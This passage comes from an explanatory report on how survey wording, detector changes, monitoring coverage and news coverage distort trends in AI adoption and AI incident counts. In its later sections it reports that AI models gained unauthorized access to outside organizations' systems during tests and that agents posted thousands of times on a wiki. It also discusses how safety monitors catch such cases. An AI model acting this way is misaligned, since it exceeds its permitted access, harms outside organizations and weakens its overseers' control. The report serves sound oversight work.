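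ChatGPT's market share fell from 68% in December to 64.5%, which allows a rough separation of the two effects. If 158 million daily visits were 64.5% of the market, the whole market had about 245 million, and 68% of that would have been 167 million. ChatGPT would therefore have lost about 36 million of the 45 million daily visits even if its share had stayed at 68%. By mid-January, according to PPC Land, total traffic had reached a peak higher than in any month since August.

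Usage also differs between weekdays and weekends. Anthropic (2026) sampled Claude conversations hour by hour for its June Economic Index report and found that personal use made up about 35% of chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Some effects last only days. On April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May, and on April 16 they dropped sharply. A tool that flags possible tax fraud could therefore show a spike every April even if people were no less honest than usual.

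Fast growth hides many of these patterns. The AI researcher François Chollet told Fortune (2023) that rapid adoption hides seasonal dips until an app is mature. Adoption is still rapid. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that visits to generative-AI websites rose 70% in the year to May 2026, or about 4.5% a month. At that rate, a month with a 4% seasonal dip would look flat. When students return, growth and the season both raise usage, which can look like a sudden surge.

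### Comparing a week with the same weeks of earlier years

To compare a count with the same season in earlier years, public-health agencies often use a method that Farrington and colleagues developed in 1996 for Britain's Communicable Disease Surveillance Centre. With common settings, it compares the current week with the same week in each of the past five years and the three weeks on either side, for a total of 35 baseline weeks.

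The method then fits a trend line to the logarithm of the baseline counts and extends it to the present. *Outbreak detection algorithms based on generalized linear model* explains that the method assumes the variance is φ times the mean, the same correction for overdispersion as above. *Bovine mortality*, a study of cattle deaths, also describes how the method gives less weight to past outbreaks, which would otherwise raise the expected count and hide a new outbreak. The method raises an alarm if the current count exceeds an upper limit calculated from the weighted trend and this variance.

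In simulations by Bédubourg and Le Strat, the improved Farrington method gave false alarms in 1.0% of the weeks without an outbreak. A plain CUSUM with its software's default settings gave false alarms in 44% of those weeks, because it keeps adding up any error in the expected count. But the improved Farrington method missed more than half of the outbreaks, while the CUSUM missed a fifth. So the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

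Most AI series are too young for this kind of comparison. At the end of 2025, a series that began in January 2024 had only one earlier December, which for weekly data means seven baseline weeks instead of 35. Those weeks can't show how much one December normally differs from the next, or whether a rise since the last one comes from steady growth or something new. If a product launch inflated the earlier December, the series wouldn't reveal it. Some software accepts less than five years of history. *EpiExploreR*, a web tool for animal diseases, uses two complete earlier years plus the current one, but two Decembers give little indication of how much Decembers vary.

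When a series is too short to show a seasonal pattern, a comparison group can help estimate the seasonal effect. Anthropic's March Economic Index report (2026) found that coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, partly because of winter breaks. PPC Land reports that the share fell by 12 percentage points in countries where students were on break and by 5 points where they were not. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the break accounts for about 7 of the 12 points, and the other 5 must have another cause, such as the casual users who were signing up at the time.

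### Launches, free offers and news

Some surges are not seasonal. The Decoder linked Gemini's gains in late 2025 to a new model and a popular image generator. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini's web traffic rose 28% that December, while ChatGPT's fell by almost 6%, so the new products more than offset the holiday slowdown. After the release of ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages devoted to images and other media rose to 7.8%, according to OpenAI. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements brought many first-time users to Claude. A free offer or a big news story can do the same, and many of the people it attracts may leave within weeks.

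These surges also raise misuse counts, because more use creates more opportunities for misuse. An analyst should mark launches, offers and major news stories on the chart before looking at the counts. AI companies release something nearly every week, so it is too easy to find a matching event afterwards. If a launch caused the jump, the rise should begin within days of it and mostly affect that product.

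### Many series, many false alarms

A team that watches 200 series, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, should expect two false alarms every period even if nothing changes. The chance of at least one in a given period is 87%. With monthly data, the team should expect 24 false alarms a year, and any of them could make headlines.

The team can demand stronger evidence by allowing each series a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 4,000, which would keep the chance of any false alarm across the 200 series below 5% per month. In the invented database, that would raise the alarm threshold from about 41 incidents to about 51, so the team would miss more of the real increases. Or it can keep the 1% rate and wait to see whether the alarm repeats the next month. If the months are independent, the chance of two false alarms in a row is 1 in 10,000 for each series, or about one such pair every four years across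 all 200. But waiting delays the response by a month, and it works less well when one cluster of reports continues into the next month.

This is harder for readers of a news story to judge, because they see one striking series and don't know how many others somebody looked at first. The choice of months matters just as much. In its first year, when nothing had changed, the invented database recorded 8 incidents in August and 32 in October, so a journalist could have written that incidents quadrupled in two months. If a regulator had responded with new rules at the end of October, the drop to 13 incidents in November would have looked like a 59% improvement.

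## Did the question or the definition change?

The wording of a form can cause a jump too large to be explained by chance or the season. NCMEC's "Generative AI" checkbox was vulnerable to this because companies interpreted the label in different ways. The US Census Bureau had a similar problem with its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the main official source on how many American firms use AI. The bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the questionnaire every twelve weeks. In late 2025, about 20,000 firms responded in each two-week round.

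From September 2023, the bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes at first. The share rose to about 5% in early 2024 and about 10% in late 2025. On November 17, 2025, the bureau changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions" and kept the rest of the question the same, and the next figure was 17%.

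Firms hardly changed their use of AI in the six weeks between the last figure under the old wording (October 5) and the first under the new wording (November 16). Poleg estimates in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that the old series was growing by 4.4 percentage points a year, or half a point in six weeks. Even at the faster pace firms reported under the new wording in 2026, six weeks would add only about one point. The wording therefore accounts for at least six of the seven points. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) also attributes the jump to the question rather than to a surge in adoption.

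### Why the bureau changed the question

The bureau had tested the old question in interviews, where it asked people at firms how they understood the question and how they chose their answer. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the findings. Some people thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't think their business produced goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

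Later data suggest that such cases were common. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) asked firms that use AI what they use it for. The most common uses were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). Production, which the old question had asked about, was among the rarest.

The U.S. Census Bureau began a new series instead of adjusting the old figures. Its May 2026 article, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, uses only data collected since December 2025. Over those months, the share of firms using AI rose from about 17% to 20%. The question's wording stayed the same, so a wording change can't explain the rise. Firms had also expected it. In late 2025, over 20% said they expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of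 2026, according to TechInformed.

According to the article, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but "didn't change significantly" among smaller ones. Use probably rose among small firms too, but by too little to distinguish from chance within each size group. Most US firms have fewer than five employees, so the national figure could hardly have risen by three points without them.

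Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the national figure at 24.6% by October 4, 2026. It had taken almost eleven months to rise another seven points, the same increase that the new wording had produced at once. A chart by Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, shows the same pattern for firms of every size, with slow growth, a sudden jump when the wording changed, and then steady growth again. The largest firms went from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026. When every group jumps on the date a new questionnaire is introduced, the questionnaire is the first explanation to check.

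### Three ways to bridge a break

An agency that has to change a question can ask both the old and new versions for a while. If it asks every firm both, it learns which firms answer them differently. But the questionnaire gets longer, and a firm that has just said no to one version may say no to the other to be consistent.

The agency can avoid this with a split sample, giving a random half of the firms the old wording and the other half the new. With 20,000 answers, a single round would have measured the Census Bureau's seven-point gap to within about one point either way, though the survey's weighting would widen that margin somewhat.

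Without an overlap, an analyst can only *splice*, which means converting the old figures to the new scale by calculation. The old series ended at about 10% and the new one started at 17%, so the analyst can either multiply the old values by 1.7 or add 7 points to them. Both methods match perfectly at the break, but they give very different pictures of the past. Here is the effect on the 5% from early 2024:

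| Method | Early 2024 | Late 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 5% | 17% | 240% |
| Multiply by 1.7 | 8.5% | 17% | 100% |
| Add 7 points | 12% | 17% | 42% |

Multiplying assumes that the firms the old question missed were always the same fraction of AI users. Adding assumes that they were always 7% of all firms, even in September 2023, when only 3.7% of firms reported using AI in production. That would mean the number of firms using AI only for office work didn't grow in the two years when chatbots spread through offices, which is hard to believe, so 42% is probably too low. The true figure could also be above 100%, because office use may have started later than use in production and grown faster.

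Any single conversion between the old and new figures is unreliable because the change in wording affected industries differently. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, reports that the new wording raised the figure for professional services by 10.6 points, or 47%, and the figure for manufacturing by 7.5 points, or 159%. Multiplying the old figures by 1.7 would put manufacturing at 8% instead of the 12% that the bureau measured, and professional services at 38% instead of 33%. Adding 7 points comes closer for both, but this comparison covers industries at only one moment, so it doesn't show how the gap changes as adoption grows.

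Borrowing a conversion from another survey can be even worse. Economists at the St. Louis Fed found that among European firms, the share using AI for any purpose averages five times the share using it in production. Applying that ratio to American firms would put AI use at about 45% in October 2025, but only 17% reported using AI when asked the new question. One likely reason is that the European questionnaire lists eight specific technologies, which may remind people of uses they would overlook when answering a single general question.

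An overlap in November 2025 would have separated the effect of the wording from six weeks of real growth, and shown how large that effect was in each industry. If the bureau had continued the overlap for a year, analysts would also have seen whether the gap widened as more firms adopted AI, which would have helped them decide whether to adjust the figures by multiplying or by adding. Even then, they could not have known for certain how firms would have answered the new question in 2024.

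### Was the change worth it?

Ara Kharazian, an economist at the spending-management company Ramp, had argued for nearly a year that the official figures were too low, and welcomed the new question. Kharazian mainly argues that much American work happens in back offices, where AI is already changing tasks, so a survey that leaves them out will miss much of AI's effect on productivity. But a Census economist who had worked on the survey told Kharazian they opposed the change because the bureau would have to start over and could no longer track how adoption had risen since 2023.

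Ramp has a stake in this argument, since it publishes a rival index of AI adoption. Kharazian also goes too far in writing that such a change makes the earlier data essentially worthless. The old series still shows how one kind of AI use grew, and Allen relies on it for the finding that adoption rose 68% in the year to September 2025.

According to Allen, the bureau chose a conservative wording for the old question to capture significant use of AI. Under the new wording, a shop that asked a chatbot for one advertising slogan counts the same as a factory that inspects every part with AI. But the interviews showed that the old wording didn't measure significant use reliably either, because people disagreed about whether it applied to them. The new question seems better for most purposes, and the bureau could have addressed much of the objection to it by continuing to ask a small random sample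 the old one.

The old question's narrow wording affected press coverage. Just before the first results from the new question came out, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old series to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen to 11%, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The fall may have been real or due to chance, but the level was low in large part because the question left out marketing, accounting and hiring. A journalist who compared that figure with the new series a few weeks later could have written an equally misleading story about a boom.

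### From "AI" to "Super Intelligence"

The bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026. In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", explains that this was formerly called AI, and gives new examples, such as generative SI for marketing or coding.

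The first result after this change was 24.2%, down from 24.6% two weeks earlier. Different firms answer in consecutive surveys, so this does not necessarily mean that adoption fell. It is fairer to compare each panel with its own answers from twelve weeks before, and Kent Applied's figures allow this comparison, assuming the panels kept mostly the same members. The first panel to see the new term went from 21.8% to 24.2%, and the second from 22.4% to 25.0%. These rises of 2.4 and 2.6 points are slightly larger than the same panels' previous rises of 2.3 and 1.8 points.

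So the new term has had little visible effect on the share of firms that say yes. It could still have had two effects that cancel out, if the unfamiliar name put some people off while the new examples reminded others of tools they use. "Do not know" answers were around 10% or 11% in late 2025, and IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that they rose to 13.9% after the change. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise, though a split sample would have shown this too.

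### Why surveys disagree in the same month

Even when nobody changes a question, two surveys can give very different figures because they count different things. These are some estimates of AI use in the United States in late 2025:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 18% | Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | 32% | Employees who work at such firms |
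| Real-Time Population Survey | 41% | People in the labor force who use generative AI for work |
| Ramp | 46.6% | Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for an AI product that month |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% | People in the labor force who work at firms that have adopted AI |

Allen compares the 18%, 41% and 78% figures. The 18% is a share of firms, with a bakery and a bank each counted as one. The 41% comes from asking individuals about their own work. The 78% comes from asking senior executives about their companies and weighting each company by its number of employees.

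Weighting firms by employment raises the adoption rate because large firms use AI more and employ most people. If nine firms have 10 employees each, one has 910, and only the big firm uses AI, then 10% of firms have adopted it, but 91% of employees work at a firm that has. Most of those employees may never use AI themselves, so the share of workers at adopting firms can be much higher than the share who use it.

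Allen thinks the mix of firm sizes in each survey probably explains a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. The Census Bureau's own data suggest that weighting explains less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting by employment raises the bureau's figure from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 of the 60 percentage points. Most of the gap must have other causes, such as who answers and what they count as using AI.

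Executives may know more about their company's AI use than whoever fills in a government form. But admitted ignorance on the form can't explain much, because even if every firm that answered "do not know" was using AI, the 18% would rise only to about 29%. Allen also mentions that executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. Other surveys of executives give high figures too. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms use AI.

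Ramp's figure comes from payments, so it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or opinion. However, Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that payment data leave out free tools and include subscriptions that employees rarely use. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses.

These differences make it easy to create a trend by accident. Allen cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%. Someone who compared the lowest estimate with the highest could have reported an eightfold rise, even though both were for the same period. Comparing each source only with itself gives a more consistent picture. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of businesses using AI rose from 46.6% to 55.9% in Ramp's data and from 17.7% to 23.8% in the Census Bureau's. Both estimates grew, although Ramp's was still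 more than twice the Census Bureau's.

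## Did detection change, or did someone search harder?

A company can keep its definition of misuse the same and still get a very different count, because it has changed the tool that finds the cases. Nearly all conversations with a chatbot are harmless, so even an accurate detector may flag more harmless conversations than harmful ones. The expected number of flags is:

flags = N × [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

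N is the number of conversations the detector checks. The first part of the bracket covers true cases and the second covers false alarms.

Suppose a company checks 10 million conversations a month and 1,000 of them involve fraud. Its detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.01%, so it flags 800 of the frauds and about 1,000 harmless conversations, or 1,800 in total. The company then installs a new detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, which flags 900 frauds and about 10,000 harmless conversations, or 10,900 in total. The number of flags has risen sixfold while the amount of fraud has stayed the same, and only 100 of the 9,100 extra flags are for fraud.

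The company may have good reasons to prefer the new detector, which misses half as many frauds. Many detectors score each item, and the company chooses the threshold above which an item is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more true cases but also more harmless ones, a tradeoff Amazon made with its over-inclusive scanner.

If staff review a sample of the flags, the share they confirm helps to show what changed. Here is how the example would look after several different changes:

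| What changes | Flags | Share of flags that are fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old detector) | 1,800 | 44% |
| Fraud doubles | 2,600 | 62% |
| Sensitivity rises to 90% | 1,900 | 47% |
| False positive rate rises to 0.1% | 10,800 | 7% |
| The detector checks twice as many similar conversations | 3,600 | 44% |

A jump in flags with a sharp fall in the confirmed share suggests a looser detector. But a rise in the confirmed share does not prove that fraud increased. If sensitivity had doubled from 40% to 80%, the flags would look the same as if fraud had doubled, because the formula multiplies the two. Telling which one changed requires evidence from outside the flags.

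Retuning a detector can also make a count fall. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier that flagged these questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut these "fallbacks" by about 85% in testing. If the new classifier catches harmful requests as reliably as the old one, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms. A monthly chart of fallbacks would drop steeply in August even if people kept asking the same questions.

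That update was partly a change of definition, since Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch and then trained it on them. The remaining fallbacks are still not a count of misuse, because the classifier continues to block questions that many legitimate researchers ask but that could also help someone do harm.

### Correcting for the detector's errors

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can run the formula backwards. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

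prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The old detector flagged 1,800 of 10 million conversations, or 0.018%. Subtracting the false positive rate of 0.01% leaves 0.008%, and dividing by 0.7999 gives 0.01%, or 1,000 cases, which is the correct number. The same correction applied to the new detector's 10,900 flags also gives 1,000 cases, so in principle it removes the whole sixfold jump.

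In practice, the company has to estimate the false positive rate, and when events are rare, even a tiny error in that estimate makes the result unreliable. If it tests the old detector on 100,000 conversations it knows are harmless, it should expect about 10 false flags, but by the square-root rule for counts, anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising.

| False flags in the test | Estimated false positive rate | Estimated fraud cases |
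|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.004% | 1,750 |
| 10 | 0.010% | 1,000 |
| 16 | 0.016% | 250 |

If the company repeated the test a month later, it could report a sevenfold rise in fraud by chance alone. With 20 false flags, the formula would give minus 250 cases. The new detector catches more fraud, but its estimate varies even more by chance. The same test would produce about 100 false flags, give or take 20, so the estimate could range from minus 1,200 to 3,200 cases.

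The correction is error-prone here because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. If a tenth of all conversations involved fraud, the same errors in the test would change the estimate by less than 0.1%. The correction therefore works well for common behavior but badly for the rare, serious kinds that worry people most.

Reading a sample of the flags is usually better, because it measures the false alarms in the actual traffic. If staff read a random 500 of the new detector's 10,900 flags, they should find about 41 frauds, probably between 29 and 54. Scaling up to all the flags and dividing by the sensitivity of 90% gives between 700 and 1,300 cases. This range is far more useful than one that includes negative numbers, and getting it takes much less reading. The estimate still relies on the sensitivity, which is hard to measure when few true cases are available for testing.

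### Traffic that nobody was checking

A detector can only flag the conversations it checks. If a company extends a detector from a fifth of its traffic to all of it, the number of flagged conversations will rise about fivefold, provided the rest of the traffic is similar.

Anthropic first released models with classifiers to block biological misuse in May 2025. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors chat with the models or rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the company's August 2026 risk report, says roughly 50,000 people produced about 133 million exchanges on these platforms during the gap. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the recording of flags, so the absence of flags from these platforms was not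 evidence that no misuse had occurred.

Anthropic later had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message that people had sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| Deliberate red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave, as a test) | 378 |
| Everyone else | 62 |

Staff read all 62, plus a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Unlike the earlier silence, this is evidence against misuse, but its strength depends on how many harmful conversations Claude Sonnet 5 would have recognized.

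If Anthropic had switched on a similar detector in April 2026 and started counting, the count from these platforms would have jumped from zero to about 110 flags a month, the average for the 1,197 flags over eleven months. Based on the breakdown, about 95% of the flags would have come from Anthropic's staff and red-teaming exercises.

Anthropic overlooked the feedback platforms in its February 2026 report, which called the risk "very low". According to The Next Web, the company now rates the risk in February as "low", rather than treating the discovery as a new development. Revising the old rating keeps readers from mistaking a change in what the company knew for a change in the risk. Anthropic also said that finding this gap made it more likely that others exist.

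Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 31, says the company has also extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its advanced agents. The wider monitoring would probably produce more flags from internal use after that date, even if the agents behaved exactly as before.

### What Anthropic found in its old transcripts

Companies can also search records they already have. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had gained access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems.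 Staff identified all three within a day of starting the review.

The search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including other tests, training environments and agent logs. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this scan found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

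The last incident to turn up was the first to happen:

| | First three incidents found | Fourth incident found |
|---|---|---|
| Event date | April to July 2026 | January 2026 |
| Discovery date | July 24 | August |
| Publication date | July 30 | September 9 |

A chart of incidents by discovery date would show none in the first half of 2026 and four in the third quarter, making it look as if the problem began in July. But at least two of the four happened in the first half. Incident databases can add further delay. The OECD monitor's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September 1 but covers events from April to July.

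The discoveries cluster in July because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look, and without that search the published count for July could easily have been zero. The office of US Rep. Casar noted in a letter that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed.

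### What does a wider search that finds nothing show?

The wider search covered about 3,400 times as many transcripts as the one in July. At July's rate of three incidents per 141,000 transcripts, it would have found about 10,000, but it found no new incidents of similar severity. The July rate did not apply to the rest of the transcripts, which makes sense because the July search had targeted tests where Claude might have reached the internet. All four incidents came from tests that a single outside partner had built, with an internet connection left open by mistake.

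Press coverage made the searches harder to interpret. Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began scanning 481 million transcripts, but The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the scan had been needed to find them. A reader could wrongly conclude that such incidents turn up about once in 120 million transcripts in any set searched. Neither that figure nor three in 141,000 is a rate for ordinary use of Claude.

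Finding no new incidents is more reassuring if the scan is sensitive. The scan found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a scan that misses half of all incidents would still find all four 6% of the time. If the transcripts had contained five more incidents like these, though, even that scan would have had only a 3% chance of missing them all. The search is therefore fairly good evidence that the transcripts contain at most a handful of other incidents of this kind.

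The search provides weaker evidence about incidents of a different kind. The second stage only examines cases that the first passes on, and the first would probably not have passed on a case with no sign of internet access. The sensitivities of the two stages also multiply, so if each catches 90% of the cases that reach it, the whole search catches 81%.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught the three main incidents. Two of the tools each caught two of the three. With so few cases, that result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. An earlier search had already found all three, and any incidents that search missed may be harder for every tool to catch.

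Incidents can also occur outside the searched records. The count of four excludes one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own testing of a Claude model. The September result also covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) reported further cases that the company considered "significantly less severe". These cases do not contradict the September result, but someone who simply added up disclosures would have recorded another increase.

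### From four incidents to "tens of thousands"

In late September 2026, a much larger number appeared. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, an Axios report based on unnamed sources, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. Ten days earlier, as Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, had reported, OpenAI had disclosed six. The two figures, and Anthropic's before them, count very different things:

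| Published in 2026 | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 30 | 3 | Incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems in Anthropic's tests |
| September 9 | 4 | The same, after further searches |
| September 16 | 6 | Safety incidents newly disclosed by OpenAI |
| September 26 | Tens of thousands | Episodes at several organizations in which models took steps that outside evaluators "would consider problematic" |

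The Axios figure has no minimum severity. It includes both failed and successful attempts, in internal testing and in the real world. Some of the episodes came from exercises similar to red-teaming. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. The definition also depends on what outside evaluators would think, and Mills doesn't say that any of them had assessed the whole set.

With a definition this broad, even a low rate can produce tens of thousands of episodes. Mills cites an adversarial test in which Claude Opus 5.5 showed one kind of flagged behavior in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 episodes, and companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. The total can grow just because a company tests more, which is usually a good thing.

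The total also depends on what counts as one incident. Anthropic reported four incidents, but one consisted of four separate runs, so the total could have been seven. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports a larger difference in what OpenAI calls the "wiki incident", where outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by the company's agents on one website. Counted by post, this incident alone would bring the total into the tens of thousands.

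Mills took the number as a sign that the problem is "orders of magnitude more complex" than the public knows. The number does suggest that the companies have published only a small part of what they are reviewing. But we can't tell from it whether such behavior is increasing, because nobody has published an earlier count with the same definition.

Much of the increase that some readers saw in September was in the number of incidents discovered, not the number that occurred. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), described the incidents as going from a trickle to a flood that month and called the Hugging Face case in July "the first real incident". But one of Anthropic's four incidents dates from January, and one of the OpenAI cases that Parekh lists took place between April and June.

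But Parekh also mentions a newer episode, on September 20, that OpenAI's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes. Agents were becoming more capable and companies were running more of them, so a real rise is plausible. Outsiders would need the event dates, a severity scale and the number of runs to tell how large it was. OpenAI said in early September that it would publish a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, and the first count that uses it probably won't be comparable with earlier ones.

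### Making the old and new figures comparable

The simplest remedy for a change of detector, as with a change in a survey question, is to keep the old version running in the background for a few months and apply both versions to the same conversations. In the fraud example, the company would learn in the first month that the old detector produces 1,800 flags and the new one 10,900. It could then compare the new detector's figure for the next month with 10,900 instead of 1,800.

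The ratio of six holds only while the amount of fraud stays the same, so multiplying all the earlier figures by six can't replace running the old detector. If fraud doubled, the old detector's flags would rise by 44%, to 2,600, and the new detector's by only 8%, to 11,800. The ratio would fall from 6 to 4.5. A detector with many false alarms can therefore hide a real increase, so fraud may have risen even if the count stays flat after an upgrade.

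During the overlap, staff should read a sample of the conversations that only the new detector flags. If most are fraud, the old detector was missing real cases and the earlier figures were too low. If most are harmless, the new detector is mainly looser. This review takes a few days and can settle an argument that might otherwise last months.

A company that didn't run an overlap can still rescore its old data by applying the new detector to conversations from before the change. Anthropic could do this for the 133 million contractor exchanges because the raw transcripts survived, even though nobody had recorded any flags. If a company deletes conversations after a fixed period to protect privacy, it has to rescore them before then. It should chart the results by event date, not by the month it ran the search.

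Rescoring old conversations with the new detector can mislead when people adapt to it. Fraudsters who know what the new detector looks for will change their wording, but the old conversations contain no such evasion. The detector may then catch a larger share of last year's fraud than of this year's, which can make a real rise look like a fall.

Random samples avoid this problem because they don't depend on the detector. For years, social media platforms such as Meta and YouTube have had people review samples of what users view, and have published estimates of the share that breaks their rules. A better detector may double the number of posts a platform removes, but the estimated share goes up only if users are seeing more rule-breaking material.

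An AI company could do the same with conversations, but rare events require large samples. Estimating a prevalence to within about 20% takes roughly 100 true cases, which means reading about 67,000 conversations for behavior that occurs in 0.15% of them, or a million for fraud that occurs in 0.01%. If reviewers wrongly label one harmless conversation in a thousand as fraud, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false cases and one real one, so a second person needs to check every conversation the first reviewer marks as fraud.

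A company can save effort by reading a larger share of the suspicious conversations than of the others, then weighting the results to match the full traffic. In the fraud example, staff might read 500 of the conversations the new detector flagged and 10,000 of those it did not. The flagged sample would give a fairly good estimate of how many frauds the detector caught. The 10,000 unflagged conversations would most likely contain no fraud, since the detector missed only 100 cases among nearly 10 million.

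When a random sample of n items contains no cases, statisticians use the rule of thumb that the true rate is probably below 3/n. With 10,000 conversations, that is 0.03%, or up to about 3,000 missed frauds among the 10 million. The sample would rule out tens of thousands of missed frauds each month, but it could not show whether the number missed had risen from 100 to 1,000.

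## Did news coverage, editors or new reporting rules raise the incident count?

Companies can search their own servers for misuse, but most other people who want to know how often AI causes harm rely on databases of news stories. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, based on the AI Incident Database. A 55% rise between counts this large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the counts depend on what journalists write about, what people submit to the database, and how much the editors have time to process.

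### From news story to incident

People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the database, and editors decide which ones qualify. According to Paeth and colleagues, the editors' guidelines define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and involves an AI system, so unproven allegations and near misses can count.

The editors combine articles about the same event into one incident, so more coverage of a famous case doesn't raise the count. Media attention adds incidents when journalists report events that none of them would have covered before, such as an AI system reportedly skipping and misannouncing names at an Arizona college graduation in May 2026.

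Daniel Atherton, one of the editors, attributes part of the rise in incidents to increased media scrutiny (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Time). Nobody has measured how large that part is. More attention to AI in general should raise the count for every kind of harm, but Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while incidents of malicious AI use, such as scams, had grown eightfold since 2022. A general rise in attention therefore can't be the whole explanation. Journalists may still have shifted their coverage from one topic to another, which would produce the same pattern.

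### What 148 new entries contained

Between May and July 2026, the editors added 148 incidents. Atherton (2026) lists them all in *AI Incident Roundup* and warns readers not to treat clusters in the list as measures of how often harms occurred. Some entries came from older news stories or systematic searches on one topic.

Kosovo is the clearest example. Reports of AI-generated media around the country's election led Atherton to look more closely at the local press, and then to work backwards through earlier coverage. This search produced most or all of the 15 entries about Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Sorting the whole batch by event date gives a very different picture from 148 incidents in three months:

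| Event date | Entries | Of which about Kosovo |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2024 | 12 | 0 |
| 2025 | 41 | 6 |
| January to April 2026 | 35 | 1 |
| May 2026 | 28 | 8 |
| June 2026 | 13 | 0 |
| July 2026 | 15 | 0 |
| No date given | 4 | 0 |

The editors added 148 incidents in three months, but only 56 of them happened in those months. The peak in May comes largely from entries about Kosovo, which voted on June 7. Without those entries, the three months have 20, 13 and 15 incidents, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

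A journalist could report this batch as either a rise or a fall in incidents. Stanford's total for 2025 works out to about 30 a month. The editors added 49 a month from May to July 2026, almost two thirds more, but that comparison counts old incidents as new. Only 19 a month happened in that period, more than a third fewer than in 2025, but those months had only just ended, while the 2025 total had already had time to collect late entries.

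Entries within the batch also cluster by topic. Eight of the eleven entries numbered 1537 to 1547 are about robotaxis. The events run from February 2025 to April 2026, but counting them by entry date makes them look like a sudden wave of robotaxi trouble.

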